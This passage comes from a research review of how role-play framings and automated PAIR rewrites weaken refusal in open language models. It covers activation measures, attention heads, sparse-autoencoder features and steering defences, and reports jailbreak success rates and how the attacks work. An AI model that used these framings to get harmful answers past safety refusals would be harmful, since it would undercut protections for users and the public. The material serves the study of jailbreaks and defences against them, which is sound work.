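| Qwen2.5 7B | Retained | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 14B | Reversed | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

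Over the words of the request, at least three quarters of the original contrast remains under role-play in nearly every row, with little difference between cases where the model then refuses and cases where it doesn't. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the contrast is slightly stronger in the reversed cases. Much less remains at the assistant-start tokens, where the reversed cases keep roughly a third to two thirds as much as the retained ones. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that the model still distinguishes the harmful request from the benign one, but the distinction has less influence where the answer begins.

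The gap in transfer remained when both groups were compared with the same reference. In the main comparison, each group's reference is its own plain contrast, so a difference between the references could produce a difference between the scores. To check this, a single reference was computed for each model and test set from separate requests. The gap was then between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the model, the test set and the minimum group size, and all 18 confidence intervals excluded zero.

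Some of this gap follows from how the groups were chosen. Without role-play, the model refuses the harmful request and answers the benign one, so the plain contrast at the assistant-start tokens includes the difference between being about to refuse and being about to answer. That part of the contrast has to shrink in reversed cases, where the model no longer refuses either request, but not in retained cases, where it still refuses one of them. Lower transfer in the reversed cases therefore partly reflects the fact that the model has stopped refusing.

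Even when the model still refuses, only 26% to 40% of the original contrast remains at the assistant-start tokens. Role-play seems to weaken the signal in all cases, and the model still refuses when enough of it remains.

Chowdhury and colleagues also checked whether the contrast shrinks or turns. The score is the length of $\delta$ relative to $r$, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In the worked example, the second contrast has 22% of its original length and a cosine of 0.45. The real figures for reversed cases in Llama on AdvBench are similar, at 29% and 0.47, whereas at the request the contrast keeps 99% of its length and has a cosine of 0.81. In all 20 combinations of model, test set and role-play setting that had both groups, the contrast was relatively shorter in the reversed cases, but it turned further away in only 13. Shrinking is therefore the more consistent difference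 between role-plays that succeed and those that fail.

### How much high retention proves

High retention is the result's most direct evidence on whether role-play hides harm from the model, but two features of the measurement make that evidence look stronger than it is.

These models process text in one direction, so the activations over a request can't depend on anything after it. The task, rules and answer cue come after the request in all four texts, so they could not have lowered retention even if they had completely changed how the model dealt with the request. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this. Only the persona and the part of the scenario before the request could affect the score, and they did have some effect. In Gemma on AdvBench, retention ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 across the four settings and was highest in the setting that produced the least harmful compliance. Transfer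 varied far more in relative terms, from 0.05 to 0.24.

The second problem is that a harmful request and its benign counterpart share a topic but can't share every word, so a contrast averaged over their tokens will include the difference in wording. That difference remains under any framing that leaves the request intact. Chowdhury and colleagues do not validate what the contrast means, and they did not run Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test on it. The figure of 0.80 may therefore overstate how much of the model's assessment survives, but it does count against the idea that role-play wipes out the difference in how the model represents harmful and harmless requests.

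A group's score also doesn't show how much retention varies between requests. Because the formula is linear in $\delta$, the group's score is the average of the scores for its individual pairs. A retention of 0.80 could mean that every request keeps 80% of its contrast, or that four requests in five keep all of it and the fifth loses it entirely. In the second case, role-play would sometimes stop harm from registering.

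A count of individual prompts would settle whether models recognize harm in a prompt and still comply, but the closest such count comes from a different setting. *SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on models that vary their computation from token to token, applied a probe for harmful intent at the last input token. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe detected danger at layer 20 but the model still gave a harmful answer. Recognition without refusal therefore does occur in individual cases, and often. But these prompts did not test role-play, and varying which layers the model runs could itself reverse a refusal.

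### Other differences between the plain and role-play versions

Every model except Gemma received a general system message with the plain request but not with the role-play. Gemma still shows the same weakening before the answer. The message can't explain much of the behavioural result, because when Chowdhury and colleagues held the system message policy fixed in a later set of runs, the average refusal rate of the three smaller models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. It could still have affected the exact retention and transfer scores of the Llama and Qwen models, since those compare the original prompts. The difference between reversed and retained cases is less likely to be affected, because neither group had the message under role-play.

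A different problem affects Gemma, which was recorded as refusing 52.7% of 520 plain AdvBench requests in the original runs but 98.8% of 257 in the later ones. Chance can't explain the difference. The later rate implies about 254 refusals, so if the original rate were also right, Gemma would have refused only about 20 of the remaining 263 requests. The most likely cause is labelling. The original rate comes from a screen for typical refusal phrases, and the later one from labels that GPT-5.1 gave after reading the answers. The reversed and retained groups depend on the original screen, which may therefore have missed almost half of Gemma's refusals. Under role-play, the same screen could have counted a refusal in unusual words as a reversal. Such mistakes would mix the groups and probably make the gap in transfer look smaller than it is.

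Under complete role-play in two of the settings, GPT-5.1 marked between 20% and 33% of the answers to benign requests as harmful, depending on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the models drifted into unsafe content, wrote ambiguous material about defence, or were misjudged. If the models did drift, that offers another reason for the weak contrast before the answer. The contrast is a difference between two averages and doesn't show which of them moved. It would shrink if the role-play made the benign request look more harmful to the model, even if the harmful request looked as harmful as before.

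### A reasoning mode, a larger model and automatically written role-play

Having Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering, which might help it detect the harm, made little difference under role-play. The model complied harmfully with 91.6% of AdvBench requests and 88.6% of HarmBench requests with reasoning on, against 97.4% and 88.9% with reasoning off. The transfer scores, 0.07 on AdvBench and 0.01 on HarmBench, describe the model's state before the reasoning begins, so they cannot show whether the harm signal recovers during reasoning and then fades again.

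*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a loss at that later point in reasoning models, without role-play. The score from a probe for the intention to refuse drops sharply at the last formatting tokens between the reasoning and the answer. These tokens are the same for every request, but the score drops only on harmful ones. Applied separately to each attention head's output, the same probe identified heads that push towards compliance at that point. A signal can evidently weaken just before an answer for reasons unrelated to a persona or scenario.

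Llama 3.1 70B resisted the role-play much better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chowdhury and colleagues tested only the security exercise, on the 520 AdvBench requests, and harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2%. The model still refused 64.8% of the requests, so this is the only comparison with a large group of retained refusals. Retention was 0.74 when the model switched from refusal to harmful compliance and 0.78 when it kept refusing. Transfer was 0.07 and 0.17, respectively. The researchers averaged these scores over all layers, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the pattern is the same.

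They also generated role-play texts automatically, with a procedure inspired by GUARD, an existing attack method. Each of the three smaller models received three candidate texts for each of 50 AdvBench requests. For 46% to 62% of the requests, at least one candidate turned a refusal into harmful compliance. In those cases, retention was between 0.88 and 0.94 and transfer was between 0.05 and 0.09. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the four hand-written texts. However, they did not compare successful candidates with failed ones, so the test can't show that low transfer distinguishes the two.

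### Restoring and removing refusal at the assistant-start tokens

To test whether the weakened signal affects behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues tried both restoring and removing it. In the edit they call repair, they added a multiple of the difference between the plain and role-play contrasts, $r - \delta$, to the activations at every assistant-start token of a harmful role-play prompt. In ablation, they took a plain harmful request, which the model would refuse, and removed the component of its activations along $r$.

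At the best layer and strength, repair brought refusal to 100% in all four settings in Llama, 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5 and 76% to 100% in Gemma. Ablation stopped 89% to 97% of plain refusals in Llama and Qwen2.5, but only 56% to 76% in Gemma. The effective layers were 10 to 12 of Llama's 32, 13 to 18 of Qwen2.5's 28 and 17 to 28 of Gemma's 42. The percentages are optimistic because Chowdhury and colleagues picked the best setting on the same requests they used to compute the edit.

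Qwen3 fits the pattern less well. On AdvBench, repair raised its refusals by 99 to 100 percentage points in two of the settings and by 0.2 points in a third. Ablation lowered plain refusals by only 6.4 points on AdvBench and by 33.7 points in the one HarmBench setting with results. A single contrast at the assistant-start tokens evidently controls much less of this model's decision to refuse.

Another series of tests used one set of requests to design the edits and another to evaluate them. The direction was the difference at the assistant-start tokens between the complete role-play and a control that kept the persona, task and rules but took the request out of the scenario. Subtracting this direction raised refusal on the evaluation requests from 0.6% to 78.6%, while random directions of the same length changed refusal by about one percentage point. Directions computed from three of the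 settings raised refusal in the fourth by an average of 43.8 percentage points, so the settings have something in common.

The effect also depended heavily on position. An edit that raised refusal by 75.1 points at the assistant-start tokens raised it by 1.8 points at the last five tokens of the request. This is good evidence that the assistant-start activations matter for the decision. It is weaker evidence that activations at the request don't matter, because the edit used a direction taken from the assistant-start tokens, and there is no reason to expect that direction to represent the same thing elsewhere.

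These edits restore something that looks very much like ordinary refusal. In the worked example, $r - \delta$ is $(5, 0) - (0.5, 1) = (4.5, -1)$, which points almost the same way as $r$. When transfer is low, repair comes close to adding back the difference between refusing and answering a plain request. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the reverse of the direction in the held-out tests had an average cosine of 0.70 with the plain contrast. In a follow-up at fixed strength, the part that overlapped with that contrast produced 38.3 of the 42.5 points of restored refusal.

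The edits therefore show that the refusal mechanism still works during role-play, since a strong enough edit makes the model refuse, but not that the model would be refusing because it had recognised the harm.

### Persona, scenario and instructions

The role-play texts combine a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues tested these separately and together in the runs with a fixed system message policy. Harmful compliance with the plain requests averaged 13.9% across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Adding only a persona raised it by 3.7 percentage points, only a scenario by 5.4 and only the closing instructions by 12.5. The scenario and instructions together raised it to 65.8%, compared with about 32% if their effects had simply added up. Using all three raised it to 80.2%.

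With Qwen3 included, the scenario and instructions together raised compliance by 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects when there was no persona, but by 9.2 points less than that sum when there was one. GPT-5.1 marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, and either interaction could change sign if all the uncertain labels were wrong in the least favourable way. Even then, the scenario and the instructions would each raise compliance when the other was present.

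Harmful compliance did not always rise in proportion as refusals fell. The refusal rate was 23.6% for prompts that combined a persona with a scenario and 23.7% for those that combined a scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first and 65.8% for the second. The remaining answers neither refused nor gave harmful help.

Next, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to undo the effect of one part of the prompt at a time by changing the model's activations. To undo the scenario's effect, they moved the assistant-start activations towards their average for the same prompts without the scenario. The table shows the results for AdvBench requests with the closing instructions but without the persona, as percentage-point changes averaged over two settings and two layers.

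| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The edit reduces harmful compliance most in the models where it also most increases refusals of benign requests. In Gemma, refusals of benign requests rose even more than refusals of harmful ones, so the edit mostly made Gemma more likely to refuse in general and is unlikely to have restored the link between recognising harm and refusing. The averages also combine very different results. In Llama, the drop in harmful compliance ranged from 25 to 91 points depending on the setting and layer. With a persona present, the same kind of edit still worked in Gemma but had no measurable effect in Qwen3.

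Personas had a small effect in these tests but a large one in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), where the persona is a direction in activation space rather than a piece of text. Steering Llama along a compliant-persona direction cut its refusals on 313 prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction in late layers partly restored refusal, but adding it in early layers did not. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

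Removing the persona direction at layer 20 undid the effect of adding it, so the refusal signal must have survived up to that point, with the persona suppressing its effect on the output. If the persona had prevented the signal from forming in earlier layers, removing the direction at layer 20 would have come too late. This agrees with the idea that role-play interferes after the model recognizes harm, although a steering vector can push a model much further than a one-sentence persona in a prompt, which may not work the same way.

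### Attention heads that carry the effect in Llama

Attention has to move information from the request to the assistant-start tokens. Each attention layer consists of several heads that move information separately, so Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the heads that matter most. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests from AdvBench, with the security exercise as the scenario. They ran each request with and without the scenario, keeping the closing instructions both times. Then, in the run with the scenario, they replaced the outputs of particular heads with those from the run without it.

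The researchers selected three attention heads in layer 15 using 32 requests, checked them on another 128, and tested them on 258 reserved ones. Replacing all three heads together cut harmful compliance on the reserved requests by 56.2 percentage points and raised refusal by 62.8. Harmful compliance fell by almost the same amount on the 128 requests, 55.5 points, so the effect doesn't come from lucky selection. Of the random groups of heads replaced for comparison, one had practically no effect and another raised harmful compliance by 16.3 points. A third cut it by 37.2 points, but that group included one of the three selected heads.

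The replacement increased refusals of benign requests by 0.4 points, compared with 33.5 points for the earlier edit in the table. The earlier edit pushes every prompt towards the same average, while the replacement gives each request the outputs from its own run without the scenario. A benign request therefore receives activations from a run in which the model had no reason to refuse. This suggests that the three heads carry information about the particular request and not just a general push towards refusal. Benign answers were already poor before the edit, with GPT-5.1 judging only 14.3% of them useful, so the small increase in refusals doesn't show that the edit leaves them intact.

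Copying the heads' outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, much less than the 56.2-point reduction from copying in the other direction. Replacing the whole attention output of layer 15 cut harmful compliance by 37.2 points without a persona but by only 8.5 points with one, so the heads that are important in the role-play without a persona may matter much less in the complete version.

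For the closing instructions, replacing the MLP in layer 10 cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points, more than replacing any other single component. Replacing a group of three heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5 points. Since layer 10 comes first, the MLP might work by changing what those heads pass on. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on 32 requests by replacing the MLP's output while holding the three heads at their original values. The reduction should have shrunk if the effect ran through the heads, but it stayed at 40.6 points, the same as for replacing the MLP alone on those requests. Similar tests did not identify where the scenario heads send their information, because restoring the suspected components weakened the effect no more than restoring nearby ones.

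Attempts to determine what the scenario heads do were no more conclusive. The heads respond to whether the prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it, but swapping their outputs between different wordings of the analysis task also changed harmful compliance, by as much as 25 points. There is good evidence that certain components influence the reversal in one model and one setting. The term "safety relay" suggests that a signal fades along a pathway from the words of the request to the decision, but no such pathway has been identified. It is also unknown whether the heads act through the contrast that refusal transfer measures.

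### How close the role-play comes to fiction

In all four settings, the model plays a professional who must produce a working document whose subject is the harmful request. None has the plot, dialogue or developed characters of a story. The security exercise is the closest to fiction because it simulates an adversary, while the historical setting asks for an account of the past. The closing instructions also include rules about whether the model may decline, and adding them alone raises compliance more than adding only the persona or only the scenario. The experiments therefore partly measure the effect of telling the model to comply, an instruction that an ordinary short story would not include.

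Fiction could weaken the harm signal earlier than these texts do. A story can put pages of events before a request, all of which can affect how the model processes the harmful words, while these texts put only a short persona and scenario first. Retention also can't directly measure the effect of rewriting a request as a scene, because it compares activations over the same request in two contexts.

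## Single features when a request is rewritten as fiction or given a pretext

Researchers can measure the same feature on a request and on a version rewritten as a scene from a story, even if the rewrite drops the original words. If a feature that is usually active on harmful requests is inactive on the fictional version, that doesn't prove the model failed to register the harm. The prompt may not push the feature towards activating at all, or it may do so while other active features suppress it.

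Suppose a feature is active when its total input is above zero. On a plain harmful request, some features add 10 to that input and others subtract 4, for a total of 6. If a framing cuts the positive part to 3, the total falls to −1. If a framing leaves the positive part at 10 but raises the negative part to 12, the total falls to −2. The feature is inactive in both cases, but in the second, the evidence of harm still reaches it.

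About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, and an attribution graph leaves them all out. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) tried to find the inactive features that matter for refusal. They hypothesize that a jailbreak can succeed by activating features that suppress the features refusal depends on.

### Drive, suppression strength and safety criticality

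Swain and Dutta score each feature on three quantities. The drive measures how well the model's activations match the pattern to which the feature responds. If $\mathbf{e}_f$ is that pattern for feature $f$, and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(P)$ is the residual stream at the feature's layer averaged over the tokens of prompt $P$, the drive is

$$\alpha_f(P) = \mathbf{e}_f \cdot \bar{\mathbf{r}}(P)$$

The suppression strength adds up the downward push from all the feature's suppressors:

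$$\gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}| \; \bar{a}_s(P)$$

Here $|w_{s \to f}|$ is the size of the connection from suppressor $s$ to $f$, and $\bar{a}_s(P)$ is the suppressor's average activation. Researchers can calculate both even when $f$ is inactive.

Safety criticality requires an intervention. Swain and Dutta take requests that the model refused, hold the feature at zero from the last input token onwards, and count how often the model now complies:

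$$SC(f) = \frac{\text{refusals that turn into harmful compliance}}{\text{refused requests tested}}$$

The final score, which they call counterfactual activation potential, multiplies the three:

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot SC(f)$$

The $z$ terms are the feature's average drive and suppression on refused requests, in standard deviations above or below the average for comparable features in the same model. Feature 97078 in layer 31 of Qwen3 8B has a score of $1.25 \times 1.08 \times 0.538 = 0.726$.

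Swain and Dutta multiplied the three parts so that a feature would score highly only if all three were high, but two negative parts also give a positive product. Feature 763 in layer 28 of Gemma 3 4B has below-average drive and suppression, yet its score is $(-0.719) \times (-0.684) \times 0.717 = 0.353$. Its positive score therefore doesn't show that other features suppress it unusually strongly.

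The drive and suppression terms carry information that activations lack. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe that used these terms for 50 features ranked a refused harmful request above a benign one 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a probe that used the same features' activations and 50% for guessing.

### Finding 50 candidates in each model

The experiments covered five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B were trained to follow instructions, while Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were base models, which have only been pretrained. Each model answered 86,157 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, and Gemini 3.0 Flash labelled every answer as benign, a refusal or a successful jailbreak.

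Zeroing every feature would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first filtered them by their activations. They kept features that were active on at least ten refused requests and clearly more active overall on refused requests than on benign ones. They then ranked these by how consistently they separated the two groups and took the top 50. In Qwen3 8B, this reduced 35,831 features to 50 in under a minute. Because of the filter, the method can't find a feature that never becomes active in ordinary refusals.

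Depending on the model, between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when held at zero. Reversing one refusal is an easy test to pass, since each candidate had up to 100 chances, but many reversed far more. The most critical feature reversed 53.8% of refusals in Qwen3 8B and 82.5% in Gemma 3 4B. Swain and Dutta do not compare these results with the effect of zeroing random features.

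Some of the reversals may not be compliance in the usual sense. In two of the three examples from Qwen3 8B, the edited model continues writing as the user, describing what "I need", instead of answering the request. Zeroing the feature may have disrupted the model's tracking of whose turn it was, as well as its refusal.

### The same features before and after a rewriting

To see what happens without editing the model, Swain and Dutta used PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a refused request until the target model complies. The rewrites present the request as fiction, technical documentation or educational material. For each feature, Swain and Dutta compared the original request with the successful rewrite.

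Feature 97078 in Qwen3 8B shows the predicted pattern most clearly. Its average activation fell from 44.1 on the refused requests to 19.9 on the rewritten ones, while the suppression acting on it rose 3.3-fold. The largest drop in the three instruction-tuned models was in a Qwen3 1.7B feature, which fell from 59.6 to 11.9. Both features were still active on the rewritten requests.

Swain and Dutta report ten features for each of four models. The table gives the number that changed in each way.

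| Model | Suppression rose | Activation fell | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B (base) | 10 | 3 | 3 |

In the three instruction-tuned models, activation fell for 19 of the 21 features whose suppression rose, but for only one of the nine whose suppression fell. Ten features became more active, by 8% to 18%. One of these was the most critical feature in Gemma 3 4B, so a jailbreak does not always reduce the activation of a feature that the model relies on to refuse plain requests.

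The results for Gemma 2 2B are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features, but only three became less active. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of the others act while the model is writing its answer, and that some respond to the length and structure of the rewritten prompt. Neither explanation fits feature 11742 in layer 22, whose activation was 90.5 on both versions of the prompt even though its suppression rose 4.7-fold.

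### Whether suppression explains the fall

The measure of suppression counts only the negative part of a feature's input. In the example with made-up numbers, it would count the change from 4 to 12 but not any change in the positive part, which was 10. If rewriting a request activates more features in general, both parts can rise, which may have happened with feature 11742. Where a feature's activation fell, the positive part may also have fallen.

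The drive doesn't show which explanation is right, because suppressors write into the residual stream and a drive calculated from that stream already includes their effect. Telling the two explanations apart would require the positive and negative inputs for both versions of each request, but Swain and Dutta report only the change in the negative inputs.

The way they made the comparison may also explain some of the fall. They chose refused requests on which each feature was most active, and a feature will usually be less active on almost any other text. They also averaged activations over the whole prompt. If a rewriting is longer and the feature responds to only a few harmful words, the average drops even if its response to those words is unchanged. Comparing with failed rewritings would help with both problems, but the analysis includes only successful ones.

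Six of the ten features in Qwen3 8B are in its last layer, including five of the six that fell. There is no later layer to carry their activity to other tokens, so their activity in the middle of a prompt can't affect the answer, and averaging it over the whole prompt is a poor measure. The sixth feature that fell, 97078, is in an earlier layer, which makes it the best evidence from this model.

The comparison omits the four highest-scoring features in Gemma 3 4B and three of the top four in Qwen3 1.7B, so it is incomplete evidence for Swain and Dutta's conclusion that jailbreaks mainly suppress high-scoring features.

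### Amplifying the suppressors

An intervention gives better evidence that suppression can cause compliance. Swain and Dutta took requests that the model refused and, without changing the wording, multiplied the activations of one feature's suppressors. Doubling them lowered the feature's activation by 24% on average and turned 9% of refusals into compliance. Multiplying them by four raised these figures to 35% and 18%, and multiplying by eight raised them to 42% and 29%. When random active features from the same layers were multiplied by eight instead, the feature's activation fell by 6% and 5% of refusals turned into compliance.

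The rewritings mostly raised suppression by two to four times, so the results at those levels are more relevant. At those levels, the edit reversed at most 18% of refusals, which suggests that suppression of any one feature explains only a modest part of a jailbreak's success.

Even this effect may not come from lowering the chosen feature. A suppressor can influence many features, and one that lowers a feature involved in refusal may also lower others like it. Amplifying the suppressors while holding the chosen feature at its original level would test this. If the model still stopped refusing, the suppressors would have to be acting through something else.

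### Why restoring one feature rarely restores refusal

Swain and Dutta tested whether undoing the suppression of a feature restores refusal, as it should if suppression is enough to explain a jailbreak. Weakening the suppressors on a jailbroken prompt made the feature more active but didn't reliably restore refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, returning single features to their level on the original request restored refusal in 27 of 182 cases (14.8%).

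They conclude that refusal depends on several features at once. Removing one can be enough to stop a refusal, but restoring one can't make up for the others that the jailbreak has disturbed. This explanation is reasonable, and it means that a feature with high safety criticality is necessary for some refusals but not sufficient.

The test is weaker than the total suggests because only three of the ten features had become less active on the rewritten prompts. Restoring each of these three brought refusal back in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from a feature whose average activation had risen from 1.3 to 24.3, so returning it to its original level presumably meant turning it down.

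Gemma 2 2B is also poorly suited to this test because, as a base model, it rarely declines a request outright. Instead it writes something else, such as a news report or a grammar exercise, and the judge counts that as refusal. An edit that only changed the subject could therefore look like a restored refusal. The same problem affects the zeroing results for this model, where some of the "compliant" continuations differ little from the originals.

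### The missing evidence on fiction alone

A diagram in Swain and Dutta's paper shows a fictional framing activating "story" features, which then suppress a safety feature. The diagram illustrates their hypothesis, not a measured case. They interpret ten of the safety features in Gemma 2 2B but none of the features that suppress them, so the paper does not show that the suppressing features respond to stories.

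Neither the main results nor the appendices report fiction separately from technical documentation and educational material. One example also seems to change the request itself. The original is a request for fabricated news, while the rewritten version is a request for a sensational article about an event openly described as fictional. If the new request is less harmful, a weaker response to it would be appropriate.

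The result that comes closest to testing fiction concerns a feature in layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B. Gemini 3.0 Flash looked at how the model's answers changed when the feature was set to zero, and described the feature as responding to manipulation and to creative or indirect presentations of harm. The feature's activation fell by 82% on the rewritten prompts. If the description is right, the feature should have been especially good at detecting such rewritings, but the description may be wrong because Gemini based it on a base model's rambling answers.

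It is also unclear how far any of these features represent harm. Swain and Dutta selected them by comparing refused harmful requests with benign ones, so the features could reflect harm, refusal or both. In Qwen3 8B, the highest-scoring features write in a direction that points away from refusal and towards the activations typical of successful jailbreaks, which is odd because these features seem to support refusal.

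### Separating harm features from refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to distinguish harm features from refusal features. They studied chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, estimated how much each contributed to a refusal's opening word, and kept the 20 most important across all layers. They repeated this for seven categories of harm. They classified features that appeared in all seven lists as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some as harm features.

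To test whether the harm features affect the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues set the harm features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. This reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they did the same to random features. So the harm features help activate the refusal features, as in the refusal traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Yeo and colleagues selected features by starting from the refusal direction, and this method would miss any representation of harm that has little to do with refusal.

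They then took harmful requests from WildJailbreak that a language model had reworded to look harmless, and used GPT-4o to turn them back into plainly harmful ones. The target models refused only 38% to 42% of these plain versions, and the comparison is limited to the requests they refused. The table shows the percentage drop in activation from the plain version to the disguised one.

| Model | Features | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
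|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10 | 5 |

In Llama, the harm features barely change whether a jailbreak fails or succeeds, while the refusal features drop much further when it succeeds. The model seems to register the harm about as strongly in both cases but respond to it less when the jailbreak works. In Gemma, the harm features lose almost half their activation in successful jailbreaks, so the harm signal itself has weakened.

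Yeo and colleagues trace most of the drop in Gemma to the final formatting tokens, where Chowdhury and colleagues also found a loss of signal under role-play. Yeo and colleagues also point out that the rewordings often hide harmful verbs and that features tend to respond to particular words. The harm features may therefore weaken even if the model still represents the harm in some other way.

Four examples in the paper suggest that wording matters more than an imaginary setting. The refusal features fell by 71% for a request posed as a hypothetical and by 45% for one set in an imagined world. They fell by 95% and 91% for two requests that used euphemistic or neutral language without a fictional setting. But four selected examples can't establish a general pattern.

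Another experiment kept the harmful request unchanged and added text after it, one token at a time. In an example from Gemma, the refusal features weakened sharply when the word "fictional" appeared. Suppressing the harm features after that point had much less additional effect. The word may have blocked the harm features' influence on refusal, or the refusal features may already have been too weak to fall much further.

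This comes closest to measuring fictional framing on its own, but it is still not very close, because the word was part of a suffix that an attack method had generated, with no story around it. Across many suffixes, the words with the largest effects were often recognisable framing terms in Gemma but looked more like noise in Llama.

Yeo and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama's full activations using plain harmful and harmless requests. It labelled 97% of the successful jailbreaks as harmful, but a random control labelled 99% that way, so the probe's result may reflect a bias towards that label rather than a surviving harm signal.

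### Restoring many features at once

If refusal depends on many features, restoring a large group of them should work better than restoring one. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba and colleagues tested this kind of defence on four chat models. They ran each harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak wrapper, and compared features over the words of the request itself. They then picked features that shifted consistently and, while the model wrote its answer, pushed them back towards their values on the plain request.

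Four of the five wrappers they used to choose the features ask the model to role-play an unscrupulous character or pretend to be in a special mode, and the fifth asks for an encyclopedia article. But the edit also worked against PAIR, the attack Swain and Dutta used. The table gives safety scores under PAIR, where 1 means the answers contained no harmful help. Each column allows a larger maximum loss than the one before on any one of three measures of general ability, each scored from 0 to 1.

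| Model | No edit | Loss up to 0.10 | Loss up to 0.25 | Loss up to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Effective protection often required editing tens to hundreds of features, which supports the view that no single feature controls refusal. The edits also reduced the model's abilities, and when only a small loss was allowed, they left most of the damage from the PAIR jailbreak in place. Instruction-following declined most consistently, which may mean that the edits and the jailbreaks both act on the model's tendency to do what the prompt asks.

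A high safety score doesn't always mean that the model refused. At the strongest settings against the other attacks, Llama's safety score reached 99.3% but its fluency score was zero, so its output was unreadable. Assogba and colleagues also show that, for a given choice of features and strength, the edit amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations at every token. Like the other edits that restore refusal, this edit can work without using whatever the model has registered about the particular request.

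In Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 top-ranked features were less active over the request when the wrapper was present, and 19 of them were inactive on all the wrapped training examples. By contrast, Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 80% of the contrast between harmful and benign requests survived role-play in the same model. But Assogba and colleagues picked these features because they changed, and didn't test harmless requests in the same wrappers, so the features may respond to something else that a wrapper alters, such as whether the request comes at the start of the message.

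The features' labels don't suggest harm either. The top feature seems to concern legal limits on speech, but others have labels about musicians, drinks, Java code and the German word "aus". Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored labels when choosing features, and found it hard to explain afterwards what most of them did. Their results show that role-play can stop many features from activating on the words of a harmful request, but not that those features had registered the harm.

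### Features that respond to several things

Even a feature with a convincing label may be active for reasons the label doesn't describe. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,500 harmful prompts that all opened by announcing a hypothetical scenario. Of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to study, and 134 of those responded to meaningful content rather than to punctuation or stock phrases. All 134 responded strongly to several categories of harm.

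One discarded feature activated on the word "here" in the opening phrase. It would have detected the hypothetical framing in this dataset very well, but it carried no information about harm or even about fiction.

Aswal and Hudelot then used the 134 features to block harmful prompts. A rule that blocked a prompt whenever any one feature was strongly active blocked 92.8% of harmful prompts but also 91.2% of harmless ones, so single features were almost useless as harm signals. Combinations of features were more informative. The best rule required eight features to be strongly active on the same token, and it blocked 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of harmless ones.

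These results come from the first layer of a very small model, where features mostly reflect individual words, and the autoencoder's training data contained no harmless prompts. Features in later layers may be more specific. There is also some evidence that units are more specific in what they do than in what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons, the individual units of an MLP, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit that activates on many subjects may therefore still add only one relevant concept at a time.

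Still, a drop in one feature on a fictional prompt is weak evidence by itself that the harm signal has weakened.

### Feature studies of frontier models

No system card from 2026 and no feature study of a frontier model appears to report how harm features behave under fictional framing. AI companies do study features in their most capable models. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its later work on Claude Mythos Preview examined features that included strategic manipulation, bypassing security, and guilt over wrongdoing, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*. These analyses examined the models' own conduct, not how they process harmful requests that users present as stories.

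The closest feature study of a commercial model tested the reverse case, in which a harmful purpose is added to a harmless question. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% when the prompt also stated that the user meant to do harm.

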